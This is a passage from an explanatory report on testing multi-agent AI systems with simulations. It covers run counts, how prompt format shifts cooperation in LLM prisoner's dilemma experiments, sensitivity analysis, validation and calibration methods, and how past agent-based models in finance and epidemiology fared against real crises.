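independent decisions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 decisions are worth about 59. A tester who counts all 1,200 will report a margin of error 4.5 times too narrow. The safe course is to treat the run as the unit of analysis and take one number from each, such as its total loss.

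The number of runs needed depends on how much those totals vary. The tester can do a pilot of perhaps 30 runs, calculate the standard deviation s between them, and choose an acceptable margin of error E for the average loss. At 95 per cent confidence, this takes about

n = (1.96 × s / E)²

runs. If s is 100,000 and E is 20,000, n is 96, and halving the margin takes four times as many. The pilot can mislead if the losses come mostly from rare collapses, because it may contain none, and s will then be far too small.

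Comparing failure rates often takes more runs than people expect. In the letter game, 7 runs out of 20 is 35 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 57 per cent. Two other versions of the prompt scored 45 per cent, and Downes and colleagues rightly treat the difference as noise. Reliably detecting a true difference between 35 and 45 per cent takes about 375 runs of each version.

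Using the same seeds for both designs can reduce this number, because both then face the same random events. This usually helps less with language models, because the seed can fix which agents wake but often not what the model writes.

### One persona in three formats

Repeating one set-up, even thousands of times, measures only the chance variation within it. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to test how much the set-up itself matters. In each of ten rounds, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets five points and the other gets none.

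The persona told each agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in its opponent's behaviour and stay competitive. The researchers wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and did 30 runs per condition. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. For DeepSeek V3.2 the difference was about 1 point. A follow-up in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), has slightly different figures and gives the change for both formats:

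| Change in cooperation from prose, in percentage points | List | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The slightly different wording of the prose doesn't explain the result, because cooperation also differed between the list and the table. These contain the same four phrases, and the table only adds labels such as "Goal", yet GPT-5.2 cooperated 23 per cent of the time with the list and 97 per cent with the table. Unreadable replies are another possible explanation, because the program counted a reply as defection if it couldn't read it after one retry. A format that produced unreadable replies would therefore make the agents look selfish. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report how often replies were unreadable. Downes and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the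 papers they reviewed did not report this.

Testing one agent alone would have given the wrong idea of the risk, understating the effect of one format change and overstating the effect of another. Against four scripted opponents, switching from prose to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, about a third of the change when two copies of the model played each other. Switching from prose to the table changed it by 59 points against the scripts, but by only 1 point when two copies played each other.

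Thirty runs were more than enough to detect the 75-point drop, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62 to 88 points. With the same variation between runs, though, they could not have distinguished a 10-point effect from random variation, and narrowing the margin of error from 13 points to 5 would take about 190 pairs of runs.

### The echo chamber and the proposed audit

In the May study's other simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted, replied and reposted for 15 rounds. When the researchers made the starting network slightly more clustered by opinion, the share of replies and reposts that stayed within one camp rose from 46 to 54 per cent, so most contact was now within camps instead of between them.

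Some smaller results did not replicate. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised the share by 2.6 points, and making them active more often had no significant effect. In October, the larger feed made almost no difference, while more frequent activity raised the share by 3.2 points. The October paper used different statistical tests, but that alone can't explain why the feed's average effect shrank. This illustrates the problem that Ye and colleagues describe.

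TRAILS, a proposed audit, lists what a tester might vary at three levels. The agent level includes the model, the persona and the memory. The interaction level covers who acts when and which actions are available, and the system level covers the network, the ranking of posts, and the size and mix of the population. A separate list covers changes in presentation, such as format and the order of instructions.

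Before seeing any results, the tester states the claim and decides how large a change would overturn it. Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything, and ask for the broadest audit when a claim will guide policy. They recommend starting with the choices most closely connected to the claim. They also recommend trying several models, since a tester who had used only DeepSeek V3.2 would have thought the list was harmless.

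### Varying several inputs at once

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the results change when inputs and design choices change. Both research groups mostly changed one thing at a time, which takes fewer runs and is easy to interpret but can miss effects that appear only when several things change together. For example, the server can answer 1,000 requests a second, and 30 agents each send 30. Raising either the number of agents or the rate to 33 gives 990 requests, which the server can handle, so neither input seems to matter. Raising both to 33 gives 1,089 requests and overloads the server.

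Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, across their whole plausible ranges. Its best-known measure is the first-order Sobol index, the share of the variation in the result that one input explains on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result, Xᵢ is the input, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when that input has a particular value and the others vary. Suppose the number of agents and the request rate are each equally likely to be 30 or 33, and Y is 1 if the server overloads and 0 otherwise. The server overloads in one of the four combinations, so Var(Y) is 3/16. It overloads half the time with 33 agents and never with 30, so the variance of those two averages is 1/16. The index for the number of agents is therefore 1/16 divided by 3/16, or one third, and by symmetry the index for the rate is the same. The remaining third of the variance comes from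 the combination of the two inputs.

To estimate the indices for k independent inputs, the tester draws two sets of N random input combinations. For each input, the tester makes another set by copying the first and replacing that input's values with those from the second. This requires N(k + 2) evaluations of the model. With ten inputs and N = 500, the tester needs 6,000 evaluations. If each is the average of 30 repeats, the total is 180,000 runs, or $270 million at the illustrative $1,500 per run. Running each combination only once would save most of this money, but chance variation would add to Var(Y) and make every input look less important.

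Screening the inputs first takes far fewer runs. In the Morris method, the tester starts from a random combination of input values, changes the inputs one after another, and repeats this from several other starting points. With ten inputs and ten starting points, this takes 110 combinations, or 3,300 runs if each combination is run 30 times. An input that hardly changes the result from any starting point can probably stay fixed in later tests. An input that matters from only some starting points is likely to interact with another input.

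The tester can also fit a surrogate to perhaps 200 combinations, which takes 6,000 runs, and calculate the Sobol indices from it with almost no further computation. The tester should first check the surrogate's predictions on some combinations that were not used to fit it. A smooth surrogate can easily blur a sharp limit such as the server's capacity, so it needs extra runs near any known limit.

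Prompt wording can be one of the inputs even though it has no numerical range. The tester can write 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and draw one at random for each combination of inputs.

### Telling an artefact from a finding

Sensitivity to wording can be a flaw in the simulation or an accurate result, depending on what the simulated agent represents. Deployed agents run on the same kinds of model and may react to wording just as strongly, in which case the 76-point shift reflects how they would behave.

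Ye and colleagues ask whether the feature that changed has a counterpart in what is being simulated. They were simulating people, and the choice between describing a person in a list or in a table has no counterpart in a real person, so they conclude that the cooperation they saw depended on how they had built the simulation. Real social networks do cluster by opinion, so the effect of clustering limits where the echo-chamber claim applies but does not discredit it.

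When a result changes with the format of the agents' instructions, its meaning depends on what the agents represent. Suppose sellers' agents in a simulated market keep prices high when their instructions are in a list but compete when the same instructions are in prose. If they are the agents under test, the shift is a finding, and their owner should test the format their real instructions will use. If they stand in for other companies' agents, whose instruction format is unknown, the tester should vary the format and report the range of results. If they represent human shopkeepers, the shift is an artefact, and the simulation can't support a claim about shopkeepers' prices until the tester has data on what real shopkeepers do.

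Before treating any shift as a finding, the tester should rule out more ordinary causes, such as unreadable replies and normal variation between runs. The tester can measure that variation by comparing two batches of runs with identical prompts. It also helps to check whether the effect appears outside the simulation, for example by running the deployed agent on recorded cases with each version of its instructions.

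In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, both agents always had the same format. A market with many owners will contain a mixture of formats, so the tester should also run a mixed population. A few agents that undercut their rivals might be enough to bring every price down.

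## Checking the simulation against the real system

A simulated result can stay the same under every change of seed, wording and format and still be wrong about the real system. If the simulated server is set to answer 1,000 requests a second and the real one can answer 2,000, repeated runs will not reveal the mistake, so the tester needs data from outside the simulation.

### Accuracy for a purpose

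In *Verification and validation of simulation models*, Sargent (2013) judges a model's accuracy only in relation to its intended use. A simulation that underestimates the server's load by up to 5 per cent is probably accurate enough for comparing two rate limits, but not for deciding whether 33 agents are safe, because 33 agents already use 99 per cent of the capacity.

Sargent recommends deciding how much error is acceptable before building the model or very early in its development. A model is invalid if it fails under any of the conditions it is meant for, and passing under many of them does not guarantee that it is accurate under the rest.

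A statistical test can reject an accurate model, which wastes the builder's work, or accept an inaccurate one, which misleads the people who rely on it. Sargent considers it extremely important to keep the second risk small. With three days of real data, a test will often find no significant difference between the system and even a poor model. It is safer to check that the whole margin of error for the difference lies within the acceptable range. Sargent also prefers that the model's users or an independent team, not its developers, decide whether it is valid.

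### From the code to new data

The tester first verifies the code using cases with known answers. For example, the simulated server should receive no requests when no agents are awake, and its backlog should be 20 requests after the first second when 34 are awake. The tester can also follow a single request through the program to check each step.

The next step is to check the evidence for each agent's behaviour, including the assumptions about how agents are related. If 40 agents each wake independently with probability 0.8, the number awake has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of about 2.5. If the standard deviation in the real server's logs is 10, something is waking the agents together, and the model's overload probability is wrong.

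The tester then checks whether the simulation reproduces the real system's aggregate patterns, such as total load or the market regularities described earlier, and next whether it reproduces the system's response to past shocks. The model with 30 agents predicts that the server needs 90 seconds to clear its queue after a ten-second outage. If the queue took four minutes to clear after a real outage of that length, the agents may be resending requests in a way the model leaves out. Past shocks become less informative as people and agents adapt to them.

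The most demanding check is to predict data that wasn't used to build the simulation. Sargent distinguishes between setting aside part of the historical record and forecasting what the system will do next. With historical data, setting aside whole incidents is better than setting aside random minutes, because neighbouring minutes are nearly identical. Forecasting is a cleaner test, because a language model can't have read about future events in training.

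For a system that produces no data, such as an ecosystem that hasn't launched, Sargent says high confidence in a model of it is usually impossible. He recommends exploring the model's behaviour thoroughly and comparing it with other valid models.

### Two models that fit equally well

Calibration means choosing a model's unknown parameters so that its output resembles real data. The tester picks a few summary statistics, known as moments, and looks for the parameters θ that minimise the weighted distance between the simulated and observed values:

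J(θ) = Σ wᵢ × [simulated momentᵢ(θ) − observed momentᵢ]²

A common choice for the weight wᵢ is one divided by the squared standard error of the observed moment, so that more precisely measured moments count more.

Suppose news moves a market's price each day by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. Trading agents sell when the price falls, which lowers it by a further fraction k of the fall. They react to that further fall too, and so on, so the total fall is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) times the original. When the price rises, they buy, which amplifies the rise by the same factor. Over 250 calm days, the real price changes had a standard deviation of 1.00 per cent, with a standard error of 0.045. The price fell by more than 1.5 per cent on 7.2 per cent of days, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

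| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, s | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Feedback, k | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of price changes | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.29% |
| Days with a fall above 1.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| Distance J | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Fall after news worth 5% | 5.6% | 10% | 7.1% |

The tester can reject Model C, because its distance is (0.286/0.045)² + (5.0/1.6)², or about 50. Models A and B fit equally well, but after news that would by itself lower the price by 5 per cent, B predicts a fall nearly twice as large as A does. The two models produce exactly the same distribution of daily price changes on calm days, so no statistic calculated from those changes can separate them, however many such days the tester observes.

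A past shock of known size could distinguish A from B. If a large sale would lower the price by 1 per cent on its own, A predicts a total fall of 1.1 per cent and B predicts 2 per cent. A single sale is weak evidence because ordinary news also moves the price by about 1 per cent on the same day, but the average over 20 sales has a standard error of only 0.22 percentage points.

### Narrowing down the candidates

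Pattern-oriented modelling, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005, makes it harder for a wrong model to fit the data. The tester accepts a model only if it reproduces several patterns at once, preferably at different levels of the system. Here, the tester could add the volume that agents sell after bad news as another pattern to match. Agents' trading accounts for half of each price move in Model B and a tenth in Model A, so sales records should rule out at least one of the models.

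Approximate Bayesian computation keeps every candidate that fits, not only the best one. The tester draws parameters at random from a plausible range, runs the model with each draw, and keeps those whose output is close enough to the data. Suppose s can be anything up to 1.2 per cent and k anything up to 0.8. If the tester keeps the draws that give a standard deviation between 0.95 and 1.05 per cent, about 500 of 10,000 remain. With half of these, the model predicts that the 5 per cent shock will lower the price by more than 6.9 per cent, and with a tenth, by more than 13.6 per cent.

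This range reflects the uncertainty better than either 5.6 or 10 per cent alone, though it depends on the assumption that k is at most 0.8. At the illustrative $1,500 per run used earlier, 10,000 runs with language-model agents would cost $15 million, so most testers would need a surrogate.

A second team can also build its own model without seeing the first. Disagreement between the two models shows which assumptions matter, but agreement is weaker evidence if both teams made the same assumption or used the same language model. Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), adds that comparing a new model with an old one reveals little about reality unless somebody has validated the old one.

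### What published simulations have checked

The review covers 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to represent human behaviour. In 22 of them, the main validation was subjective, often a judgement of whether the agents seemed believable, and 15 of those used no other kind. Sargent accepts the opinion of people who know the real system as one validation technique among many, but some of these studies relied on crowd workers, and others had a language model judge the agents. In the preprint of the review, Larooij and Törnberg also reported that most studies drew their conclusions from a single run.

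Objective comparisons often measured something irrelevant to the simulation's purpose. A simulation built to study a social network's algorithm might be compared with real posts on writing style, even though the algorithm's effect depends on who sees and shares what. One group measured behaviour instead and found that early likes and dislikes on a simulated Reddit influenced agents more than they influence people. Reading the posts would not have revealed this difference, which would probably lead a tester using those agents to overestimate herding.

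The review's search ended in March 2025. It excluded simulations in which agents only complete tasks, so the review's figures don't describe tests of deployed software.

### Producing a failure and explaining it

A simulation can produce exactly the right pattern for the wrong reason. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce people's ability to multiply, but most people don't multiply that way. To explain a phenomenon, a modeller has to say which parts of the simulation correspond to which real causes, and give evidence for the match. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model without this connection cannot test interventions.

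Suppose the market's operator considers a rule that halves the agents' selling after a price fall. The rule reduces the crash from 5.6 to 5.3 per cent in Model A, which is barely enough to justify adopting it, and from 10 to 6.7 per cent in Model B.

The usual defence is that exploration may need only a possible mechanism, and Zhao and colleagues accept this. Schelling's line of stars and zeros is valuable although it doesn't describe any real city. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language-model simulations can serve the same purpose, because a simple model is itself an explanation, whereas nobody fully understands why a language model gives a particular reply. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) defend exploration if the pattern persists across seeds, reworded prompts and different models, and if evidence could contradict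 it. They consider precise numerical forecasts with unconstrained language models unsupported.

The defence is fairly convincing when the simulation is used to look for failures. Even if the mechanism behind a simulated failure is doubtful, engineers still have something to look for, and they can often check with little effort whether the real agents could fail in the same way. The defence does not support claims that a safeguard works or that a failure is unlikely.

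### When the simulated agents are the real software

Much of this criticism applies to simulated people. If the trading agents in the example are the software that companies will deploy, the tester can measure k directly instead of inferring it from months of prices, by showing the agents a 1 per cent fall and recording how much they sell. The tester can then repeat the test with a 5 per cent fall, in case the agents react differently.

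The tester also needs evidence that the simulation's tasks, users, tools, timing and mix of agents match the real system. The tasks matter because an agent that behaves well with routine orders may not with a disputed one. Real users will give vaguer instructions than a tester writes, and will change their minds halfway through. If the simulated payment tool always responds immediately, the test won't show what the agent does when the real one times out. Timing determines whether 40 agents act together or in turn. The mix of agents matters too, as their behavior in Emergence World suggested.

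Taillandier and colleagues warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes poorly validated agents look credible. A test that uses deployed software risks the reverse, since real agents can make an invented environment look credible.

### Language models in place of people

A simulation still needs stand-ins for customers, employees and other people. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026) cites studies in which models with suitable prompts gave reliable personality scores that matched their assigned personas. But it also cites studies in which larger models' choices were no more human-like than smaller models', and in which most leading models failed to reproduce people's biases in answering surveys, often erring in the opposite direction.

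*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on 30 tests drawn from 15 studies of people. Each model averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. Some set-ups scored above 95 on particular tests of behaviour.

Those high scores are less reassuring than they look. If a behaviour is r times as common in one experimental condition as in the other, in the direction found in people, and r is between 1 and 100, the score is

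50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

A score of 50 means that the experiment had no effect on the agents. If 70 per cent of agents reveal something private in one condition and 50 per cent in the other, they score 54, even if the difference between conditions is the same for people. To score above 95, agents must show the behaviour more than 63 times as often in one condition as in the other, which probably means that they exaggerate the human effect.

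A single score also hides which effects the agents get right. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes testing agents one effect at a time, against human findings that follow-up evidence supports. A tester can then choose the effects that matter for the failure being studied. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists validation methods that include comparing what simulated and real consumers would pay on average, and comparing how their demand changes with price. The second comparison is much more important for a simulated shortage.

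The simulated agents also need to match how much real people differ, not just the average person. Suppose each of a bank's 15 depositors withdraws once a certain number of others have done so. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 14. The first depositor withdraws unprompted, which triggers the second, and eventually everyone withdraws. If 15 simulated depositors all have a threshold of 7, the average is the same but nobody withdraws. Language models that give overly similar answers could therefore hide a bank run, and in other situations they could cause one.

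### A validation protocol for an unobservable system

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, give an example of careful validation when there is no real system to compare with. They simulated companies that develop AI models, along with their customers, funders and regulator, to find out what happens when benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI models, are private instead of public. They mainly measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and how well the model satisfies customers who need the ability the benchmark tests.

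Following Sargent, the builders stated the accuracy they required: the simulation had to match the direction of each effect and the order of the conditions, but not the exact numbers. They rated each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored to evidence or stipulated. They had designed the model to produce some patterns, such as a lasting loss of customers after a serious incident. They separated these from patterns that no rule specified, such as one company coming to dominate, because a pattern they had built in is not evidence that the model is right.

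In ten runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three in every run. When fixed rules replaced the language model, 12 of the 13 gaps moved in the same direction as before. In a control that made the benchmarks private without changing what they measured, each gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, about what chance would produce.

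These checks show that the result follows reliably from the model's assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Both versions used the same scoring rules, with weights the researchers set by hand. When they started the rule-based version with a different set of benchmarks, two of the three gaps no longer widened. Dave and colleagues therefore present the result as a hypothesis to test on real benchmarks.

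### Predictions published before the runs

Modellers who see the results before deciding what counts as success can easily find a reason to call them a success. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) guarded against this by pre-registering the predictions and the limits for passing them before running the experiments. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Qian was studying the agents themselves, so the study didn't have to assume that they resembled people.

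In the first experiment, agents bet on the outcome of three hidden coin flips after seeing different clues. The main prediction was that the difference between two agents' rates of wealth growth, G, would equal the difference in the information they claimed to have, I:

G₁ − G₂ = I₁ − I₂

The largest deviation was 0.0457 nats, just inside the limit of 0.05. (A fair coin flip contains 0.693 nats of information.) The equation holds automatically if the agents report exactly correct probabilities, so the test mostly measures how accurate their reports are.

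Five of the six predictions about betting passed. The sixth, that agents with identical clues would end up equally rich, held in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents bet everything they had, so a single round of differing bets could permanently ruin one of them.

In the second experiment, 20 agents chose among 16 positions. A reward drew them towards position 12 and a bonus towards position 0. A theory predicted that the group would respond smoothly to changes in either incentive, provided the agents stayed spread out. The theory required a variance of at least 5.31, but the variance never exceeded 4.85 in 72 runs. None of the nine combinations of reward and bonus met this requirement, so under the published rules Qian recorded the question as unanswered instead of fitting the theory.

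The agents switched positions abruptly. When the bonus was larger than the highest reward, all 20 moved to position 0. With a bonus of 6 and a top reward of 8.4, seven runs ended at or near the reward and one ended almost at the bonus, although the conditions were identical. A smooth model calibrated on data far from the switching point would have fitted that data but missed the jump.

Qian amended the plan three times, each time before the runs that the change affected. The last amendment followed a first attempt in which the program could parse only 36 per cent of the agents' replies in the betting market. Model use for the whole project cost $138.76, so expense is not a good reason to skip pre-registration in small tests. But the experiments used one model in small invented games. A company would have to register predictions about its own market and test them on data from it that nobody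 has seen yet.

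## How well agent-based models have anticipated crises

Few ecosystems of language-model agents have existed long enough for anyone to compare a simulated failure with a real one. Economists and epidemiologists have used agent-based models for much longer, so we can check some of the models' predictions against what happened.

Scoring every prediction by the same criteria makes it harder to remember only the successes. The criteria are whether the modellers published the prediction before the event, whether it was specific enough to be proved wrong, whether a simpler method did as well, and whether anyone acted on it. The last criterion matters because an accurate warning can prevent damage only if it changes a decision.

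An explanation that modellers produce after a crisis can be valuable, but it does not count as a prediction. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) repeat a common criticism that agent-based models have enough adjustable parameters to match any pattern in past data.

### Smaller price steps on Nasdaq

In 2001, the US stock market Nasdaq cut its smallest price step from 6.25 cents to one cent, a change called decimalisation. Beforehand, the company BiosGroup built an agent-based model to predict the effects. Outkin, who helped build the model, describes it in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (2012). Simulated investors and market makers traded a single stock. Nasdaq gave the team audit records showing which market maker had made each trade, so the team could partly reconstruct the market makers' strategies. Some simulated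 traders learned by trial and error, so that they might find strategies no real trader had discovered yet.

The team published results from the simulation in 2000, and Nasdaq began the change on 12 March 2001.

| Prediction | What followed, according to Outkin |
|---|---|
| Prices reflect a share's value less well | Strong but indirect evidence for this |
| Trading volume rises by 15 to 600 per cent | Not stated |
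| The effect on investors' wealth is ambiguous | Not all types of investor benefited |
| Market makers' strategies change abruptly | Clear support |
| Gaps between buying and selling prices may cluster more at certain values | Nasdaq reported significant clustering of quotes |
| Parasitic strategies may work better | More traders stepped in ahead of customers' orders |

The predictions were made before the event, but most were too vague to be proved wrong. The prediction about volume would have counted as a success whether volume grew by a sixth or became seven times as large. The predicted effect on wealth was ambiguous, which made it hard to refute. The modellers also evaluated their own predictions, first in *Validation*, a chapter of their book on the project (Darley and Outkin, 2007), and then in Outkin's paper.

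Simpler methods would have produced at least two of the six. Market makers had already changed their strategies abruptly in 1997, when Nasdaq cut the price step from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth. The growth of parasitic trading follows from arithmetic. A trader who wants to buy 1,000 shares ahead of a customer has to bid one step more, which costs $62.50 when the step is a sixteenth of a dollar and $10 when it is a cent.

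Outkin doesn't mention Nasdaq changing its plans because of the simulation, but the simulation did produce a reasonable list of side effects to watch for. Outkin adds that high-frequency trading, which critics often associate with predatory behaviour, became very popular partly because of decimalisation.

### The 2008 financial crisis

No agent-based model seems to have forecast the 2008 crisis in a form that anyone could have acted on. In 2009, Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley argued in *Nature* that economists should build agent-based models. In a passage quoted in *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, they said useful forecasts of the real economy might be possible in principle, but called this "a huge undertaking".

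The standard models had done no better. Central banks mostly used DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, in which households and firms plan optimally and hold rational expectations. Poledna and colleagues note that the versions used before the crisis largely neglected the financial sector. Later versions that include it forecast better in periods of financial distress but worse in calm ones, so forecasters would need to know whether a crisis is coming to choose the better version.

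John Geanakoplos, Robert Axtell, Farmer and colleagues later built an agent-based model of the housing market in Washington, DC, one of several housing models that *Explaining herding and volatility in the cyclical price dynamics* (2020) cites. In preliminary results published in 2012, they attributed much of the boom and bust to changes in how much buyers could borrow against a house, and less to interest rates. This explanation is useful because it shows a regulator which rule to examine. But the modellers already knew that prices had crashed, and they would probably have revised a model that didn't reproduce the crash.

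### COVID-19 deaths in Britain

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published estimates from a model later known as CovidSim, which simulates individual people meeting at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything differently. The researchers called that condition unlikely, so the figure is a stress-test result rather than a forecast.

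A textbook formula gives almost the same number. If each infected person would infect R others in a population without immunity, the share z who eventually catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

With Imperial's assumption of R = 2.4, the fraction of people infected, z, is 0.88. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and Imperial assumed that 0.9 per cent of infections would be fatal, which gives 515,000 deaths. The match with Imperial's result is partly luck, because only 81 per cent of people in the simulation caught the virus. Still, this calculation shows that the toll could be around half a million without simulating individuals.

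The simulation was more useful for comparing policies. In the simulation, isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 apart from others cut deaths by about half and peak demand for intensive care by two thirds, though that demand was still at least eight times the hospitals' emergency capacity. The formula cannot distinguish household quarantine from school closure. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* nevertheless argues that more complex models add little for setting policy, because their extra parameters bring more uncertainty and most policymakers find them harder to understand.

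*The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) measured how uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs affects its predictions. The researchers narrowed the model's 940 parameters down to the 19 that seemed to matter most, then ran it 3,000 times for each of two scenarios with strict measures. The relative spread of the results was three times the average relative spread of the inputs in one scenario and twice in the other. Imperial College London had reported 8,700 deaths for the first scenario. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and some runs produced five to six times as many.

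Neither range captured the actual death count well, and the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Better parameter values might not have fixed this. According to evidence to the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, summarised by NHS Providers, none of the government advisers' core models initially included care homes or hospitals, because the modellers had adapted them from influenza models, and influenza spreads mainly through schools. Edeling and colleagues point out that Imperial never claimed its settings would match the deaths of the following months.

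The government acted on the warning, though it is hard to say how much of its response was due to one model. Imperial's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020) reached the government's scientific advisers on 3 March, but they also heard from several other universities. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

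*Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) gives two reasons why the advice may have had less effect than it should have. The advisers adopted Imperial's estimate of the fatality rate as a "reasonable worst case", which planners take to mean unlikely. The government also had not told the advisers early on that overwhelmed hospitals were the outcome to avoid. This is like having results from a simulation test without an agreed threshold for failure.

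### Britain's fall in output

Lockdown then caused an economic shock, and a team at Oxford tried to calculate how it would spread between industries. *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, released on 21 May 2020, forecast that UK output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1 per cent. In May, the median forecast of other institutions was a fall of 16.6 per cent, and the Bank of England's was 30 per cent.

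*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the paper, describes how the model works. The model is only loosely agent-based, because a single firm represents each of 55 industries. Each simulated day, firms hire or dismiss workers, order supplies, produce what they can and share it among their customers. A firm stops production if it runs out of a critical input. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals as well as iron, so a model that treated every input as essential would stop steel production when restaurants closed. The researchers therefore used a survey in which industry analysts judged which inputs each industry could do without for two months.

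The forecast was specific and came before the official figure, although more than half of the quarter had already passed. It also beat the main alternatives. But the average error for individual industries was about 14 percentage points, and the model did badly on vehicle manufacturing and air transport. Errors in different industries must have largely cancelled out.

To test whether they had been right or just lucky, Pichler and colleagues reran the model with 30 combinations of assumptions about the size of the shock and how easily firms can manage without inputs. Severe shocks with inflexible firms made the simulated economy collapse almost completely, and mild shocks with flexible firms produced too small a recession. Several combinations in between fitted well, so the correct total is not enough to identify the right one, as in the earlier calibration example where two models fitted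 the same calm days.

### Forecasting an ordinary decade

A single good forecast could be luck, so Poledna and colleagues tested a model of the Austrian economy over many quarters. It has one agent for every person and company in the country, including 8.9 million people. They started the model in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each start and averaged the results. They compared the averages with forecasts from a DSGE model and from a rule that uses only the latest growth rate g:

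next quarter's g = a + b × this quarter's g

Here a and b are constants estimated from past data. The table compares typical errors in forecasting the level of GDP.

| Quarters ahead | Error of the one-line rule | DSGE model | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52% | 1.1% smaller | 1.7% smaller |
| 4 | 1.26% | 8.2% larger | 5.5% larger |
| 12 | 2.89% | 3.7% smaller | 2.7% larger |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so the simpler method did as well. In forecasts three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was 49 per cent lower than that of a statistical model with eight variables, but the one-line rule's error was 50 per cent lower, which suggests that the eight-variable model was a weak benchmark. An earlier version of the paper, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), said the agent-based model could "significantly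 outperform" standard ones in the long run, while the published version says only that it can compete with them.

The test also used revised statistics that a forecaster would not have had at the time, and the decade contained no crisis like those of 2008 or 2020. The model's advantage over the one-line rule is that it can forecast single industries and show how a lockdown affects them.

### What central banks do with these models

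Central banks study agent-based models, but there is little public evidence that any has made a major decision mainly because of one. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents software for economic simulation, cites a 2016 Bank of England article on the method and a 2021 Bank of Italy model for analysing property-lending rules. Axtell and Farmer's review of the field covers banking regulation, systemic risk and housing, according to *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025).

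Agent-based models have usually supported rules that were already in place, as the Bank of England's housing model did. In 2014, the Bank limited the share of new mortgages that lenders could grant at 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. It published the model in 2016, and a similar limit in the model made house-price cycles milder.

This may change as forecasts improve. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) describes a recent shift from reproducing general patterns to forecasting actual figures. A bank that only wants next year's growth rate still has little reason to replace a one-line rule with a model of millions of agents.

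### Missing failures and prevented disasters

These cases are a biased sample, because researchers seldom publish a model that predicted nothing and few people remember a published forecast that missed. For the British output forecast, a number picked at random between 16.6 and 30 would have had a 9 per cent chance of landing within 0.6 points of the official figure. If 20 teams had each picked one, there would have been an 85 per cent chance that at least one came that close. The Oxford team's forecast was not a random pick, but the calculation shows why a single success is weak evidence. A public register of predictions, including the failed ones, would help correct the bias.

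A warning that people heed may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. The UK recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Week's *UK’s COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes* (2025). This figure does not refute Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths, because people changed their behaviour, the government imposed lockdowns and vaccines arrived.

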